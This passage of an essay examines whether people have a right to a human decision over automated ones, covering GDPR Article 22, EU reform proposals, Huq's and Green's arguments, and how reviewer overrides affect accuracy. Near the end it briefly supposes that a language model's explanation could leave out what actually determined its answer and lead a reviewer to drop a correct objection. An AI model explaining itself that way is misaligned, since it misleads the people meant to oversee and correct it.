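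The reach of Article 22 depends largely on the word "solely". According to guidance from European data protection authorities, a decision falls outside the article if a person meaningfully reviews it, but a token review isn't enough. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice extended the article to some systems that only produce a score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had argued that it only supplied scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it.

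In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify EU digital law. As the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, the article now gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but the new version would instead set out when organisations may make them. The contract exception would also apply even if a person could have made the decision, so a bank that employs loan officers could still say that automated lending was necessary for its loan contracts. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, opposes any rewriting of the article. Its *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* (2026) argues that the change would make automated decisions normal in areas such as employment and public administration.

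The member states' negotiators have tried to keep the right while accepting much of the practical change. The Council of the EU's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that preserves the prohibition and its limited exceptions. However, under an accompanying recital, which guides interpretation, automation can be necessary for a contract even when it isn't the only way to make the decision. The negotiators had left both parts unchanged by June, according to the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026).

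The Council approved its position on the whole package on 21 October 2026, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). It must still negotiate with the European Parliament, and The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that those talks will start only once the Parliament agrees its own position. The existing Article 22 remains in force for now.

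Britain kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits solely automated decisions unless they rely on sensitive data such as health records. People can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

### Huq's case against a general right

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the legal scholar Aziz Huq asks what could justify such a right against the state, and rejects it as a general right. Some later papers nonetheless cite the article in support of the right, perhaps because of its title. Huq focuses on decisions that governments make in large numbers and have plenty of past data about, such as those on welfare claims and bail. He also thinks that human and machine decisions differ less sharply than they seem. People are involved in designing any system, so those who demand a human decision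 are asking for a person to be involved at a particular time.

Huq considers four possible grounds for the right, beginning with accuracy. He argues that people decide better than machines only sometimes, so accuracy does not always give everyone a reason to want a human decision. Predictive tools often produce fewer false positives and false negatives than most human decision-makers. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, under pressure from residents, stopped using a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes, and the people who took over found far fewer. Where a tool is inaccurate or biased, Huq would improve it, which he thinks may be easier than removing the same faults from officials, but a right to a human decision could prevent that improvement.

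The next ground is people's interest in taking part in the decision and hearing the reasons for it. Huq doubts that human officials serve this interest well. A defendant with no legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm. Officials also make many serious decisions without giving reasons, as when police stop someone in the street or the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case.

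Huq adds that a machine may sometimes be better for a person's dignity, because a human official is a powerful stranger who examines the person's flaws, perhaps in public, and may simply dislike him. Coglianese defends Huq's conclusion in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*. He points out that eBay's automated dispute-settlement system works well enough that customers who have used it are more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. Huq suspects that the wish for human contact may fade as people grow up with automated decisions.

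The third ground is critics' claim that the machine doesn't reason and that it judges people as members of groups. Huq finds that this doesn't justify a general right to a human decision either. As Chiao's two bail hearings showed, human decision-makers generalise too, and they can overlook what is unusual about a person.

Finally, automated decisions might harm society as a whole, for example by giving governments more power to sort people and predict what they will do. This worry is reasonable, but an individual right to a human decision is a poor remedy for it. If one claimant in 100 insists that an official decide their case, the agency still has its data on the other 99 and can use the program on them. A legislature that feared this power would do better to limit what data the agency may collect.

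Huq instead proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. In statistics, a model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. For example, about 12% of the people it gives a 12% chance of needing help do need it. Huq's right would also cover due process, privacy and equality, which it needs to do because calibration alone is a weak requirement. If 12% of all claimants need help, a program that gives every claimant a score of 12% is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish those who need help from those who don't.

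Huq would also keep machines out of decisions where there is nothing suitable to predict, as when an employer has no good measure of how well people do their jobs, and out of decisions that require a moral judgement. The need for moral judgement probably rules out letting a program choose the length of a prison sentence, though not letting it predict whether the prisoner will reoffend. In practice, Huq would leave many of the most serious decisions to people, even though he denies that there is a general right to a human decision.

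### A reply on behalf of the right

Huq's article contains a good example for the other side, taken from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only when a conscientious official looked into the result.

A well-calibrated system can still make mistakes like this, because calibration is about groups. The model was well calibrated for people who gave the same answers as the man with epilepsy, but he was one of the 12% of them who needed help. He would lose if he sued the agency on the grounds that its model was badly calibrated.

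Huq could answer that due process, which is part of his proposed right, should give the man a chance to mention the dog. It should, and a language model could now process what he writes. But the man can't easily tell whether what he wrote affected the decision. To find out whether the system responds properly to new facts, someone would need access to the software, many other people's claims, and probably a statistician. Asking to speak to an official requires none of this. A defender of human review can therefore present it as a simple remedy for people who can't check the machine, without claiming that officials are wiser.

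People also differ in whether they find it more degrading to confide in a stranger or in a machine. This supports an opt-out, which lets people choose. But the choice isn't real if the official takes months longer than the program. As Woods would point out, other people may also bear the risk of someone's choosing a human. A defendant who asks for a human bail judge because he expects to charm her may endanger the people he has threatened.

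Huq asks whether any of the four grounds supports a general right to a human decision. Several reasons too weak to support that right separately might together support a narrower one, such as a right to have an official review any refusal that seriously affects someone's life. The case for the narrower right seems stronger, but only if review does some good.

### What the policies ask of people

Green doubts that it does. He examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by their requirements.

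| What the policy mainly asks for | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on decisions made "solely" by a system | 20 | Article 22 |
| Human discretion to depart from the system | 14 | A child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania |
| "Meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's rules on facial recognition |

Limits on "solely" automated decisions don't affect most of the systems that have caused public anger, because in courts and welfare agencies a person usually makes the final decision already. The limits may also encourage an organisation to add someone who approves whatever the system produces. Twelve of the policies in this group give people a right to human intervention after the decision. But people have to know about the right and be able to use it, and by then the decision may already have harmed them.

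Policies that rely on discretion assume that people will use it well. The Allegheny tool predicts whether a child is likely to be removed from home within two years, and staff use the prediction when deciding which families to investigate. The county has said the tool has few, if any, unintended bad effects because workers are willing to use their own judgement.

Green finds that the research mostly contradicts this assumption. People often defer to a system, missing problems it doesn't flag and following its advice even when other evidence shows the advice is wrong. They also reject good advice. In several experiments, a prediction from an algorithm made people more accurate on average, but they usually misjudged when to depart from it. Some people also showed racial bias in how they used the predictions. Most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied fit this pattern.

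The policies that ask for "meaningful" input come closer to describing good review. Together, they set much the same expectations for a reviewer as the ICO's current guidance, and several warn against relying too heavily on the system's answer. These aims are sensible, but putting them in a policy doesn't enable reviewers to achieve them. Zerilli and colleagues argue that supervisors tend to stop checking a system that is nearly always right.

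Green also objects that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a bad system. An agency can answer every criticism by saying that a person is in charge, then blame that person when something goes wrong. He wants agencies to justify in writing why they should use an algorithm at all, and to provide evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this document before the agency could start using the algorithm. He doesn't want agencies to keep bad algorithms and just remove the human reviewers.

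### How a good reviewer can make things worse

A reviewer can catch most of a system's mistakes and still make the final decisions less accurate. Suppose the benefits agency's system refuses 1,000 claims, 100 of them wrongly, and an official reviews every refusal. She reverses 60% of the wrong refusals, but also 10% of the right ones. She has corrected 60 mistakes and made 90 new ones, so the number of errors rises from 100 to 130.

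The result depends on how good the system was to begin with. The official is equally skilled in each row of this table.

| Wrong refusals by the system | Mistakes she corrects | Mistakes she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 180 | 70 | 190 |
| 100 | 60 | 90 | 130 |
| 20 | 12 | 98 | 106 |

A human reviewer is very useful when the automated system is poor. When the system is good, it makes few mistakes for her to correct, so her overrides are more likely to replace correct decisions with wrong ones. In general, overrides improve accuracy only if more than half of them are right.

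Accuracy doesn't measure how much harm each mistake does, though. Her new mistakes give money to people who don't qualify, while the ones she corrects would have left people without help they need. In the second row, review does more good than harm if a wrong refusal is more than one and a half times as bad as a wrong payment. Many people would say it is, at least for a benefit meant to keep people safe at home.

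The effect of review also depends on which cases she sees. Suppose she reviews a refusal only when the claimant asks. Half of the 100 people who were wrongly refused ask, because they know something is wrong, and so do 90 of the 900 who were rightly refused. With the same skill as before, she corrects 30 mistakes and adds 9, so the number of errors falls from 100 to 79. She also has 140 files to read instead of 1,000, so she may read them more carefully. A right to contest can therefore improve decisions even when routine review makes them worse, although it doesn't help the 50 people who were wrongly refused and never asked.

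### People and machines together

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. This contradicts the assumption, sometimes made by supporters of review, that a person and a machine working together must do better than either alone.

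Combining people with AI tended to beat either alone when the people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better. One plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI has got it wrong. Combinations also lost accuracy when people had to make a decision, and did better when they had to create something, such as text.

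This is a problem for the usual compromise. An agency that follows the outperformance requirement will automate a decision only when the system is better than its officials, which is when their involvement is most likely to lower accuracy. If the officials are still better, they should probably keep making the decision, with the system's help.

The pooled experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so they are weak evidence about people working with the language models of 2026. A current model can explain its answer and respond to questions, which could help a reviewer find a mistake. It could also lead the reviewer to drop a correct objection, especially if its explanation leaves out what actually determined the answer. In most of the experiments, participants used the AI on every case rather than hearing appeals from people who had something to add, so the average is a better guide to routine checking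 than to a right to contest.

### What review can still do

An appeal can give someone a hearing even if the reviewer predicts less accurately than the system. The official who reads the appeal of the man with epilepsy needs to find out that the dog has died and understand why this matters, but she doesn't need to be better than the system at estimating risk from his answers. The best bail judges seem to have improved on the algorithm in a similar way. An agency could let a reviewer reverse a decision only if she can name a relevant fact that the system had wrong or didn't have. This would prevent many bad overrides based only on a feeling that the score is too high or too low.

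Review can also correct rare but gross errors, such as confusing two people with the same name. These may hardly affect a system's measured accuracy, but they can ruin someone's life, and a person can often recognise them at once. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues found some evidence for this in Allegheny County, where a technical fault had caused the tool to show some incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong. Green mentions this study as an exception to the general pattern. It concerned mistakes in the calculation, which experienced staff may find easier to notice than an ordinary wrong prediction.

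A reviewer can also answer for the decision. If she reads the man's file, talks to him and still refuses the claim, he at least knows who refused him and can ask her why. Susienka might accept that the reviewer then bears the moral weight of the refusal, if she has really made the decision herself. A reviewer who has four minutes for each file can't do that, and naming her as the person responsible mostly protects her managers. She can fairly answer for how she handled the claim, but the managers who bought the system and chose its cut-off should answer for those choices.

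An agency can check whether its reviewers are helping by sending a nurse to visit a random sample of people whose refusals the reviewers reversed and another of people whose refusals they upheld. If most of the reversals were mistakes, the agency can limit the reviewers to correcting errors of fact and considering new evidence. If many of the people whose refusals were upheld can't cook or wash safely, the reviewers are probably deferring to the system too much.
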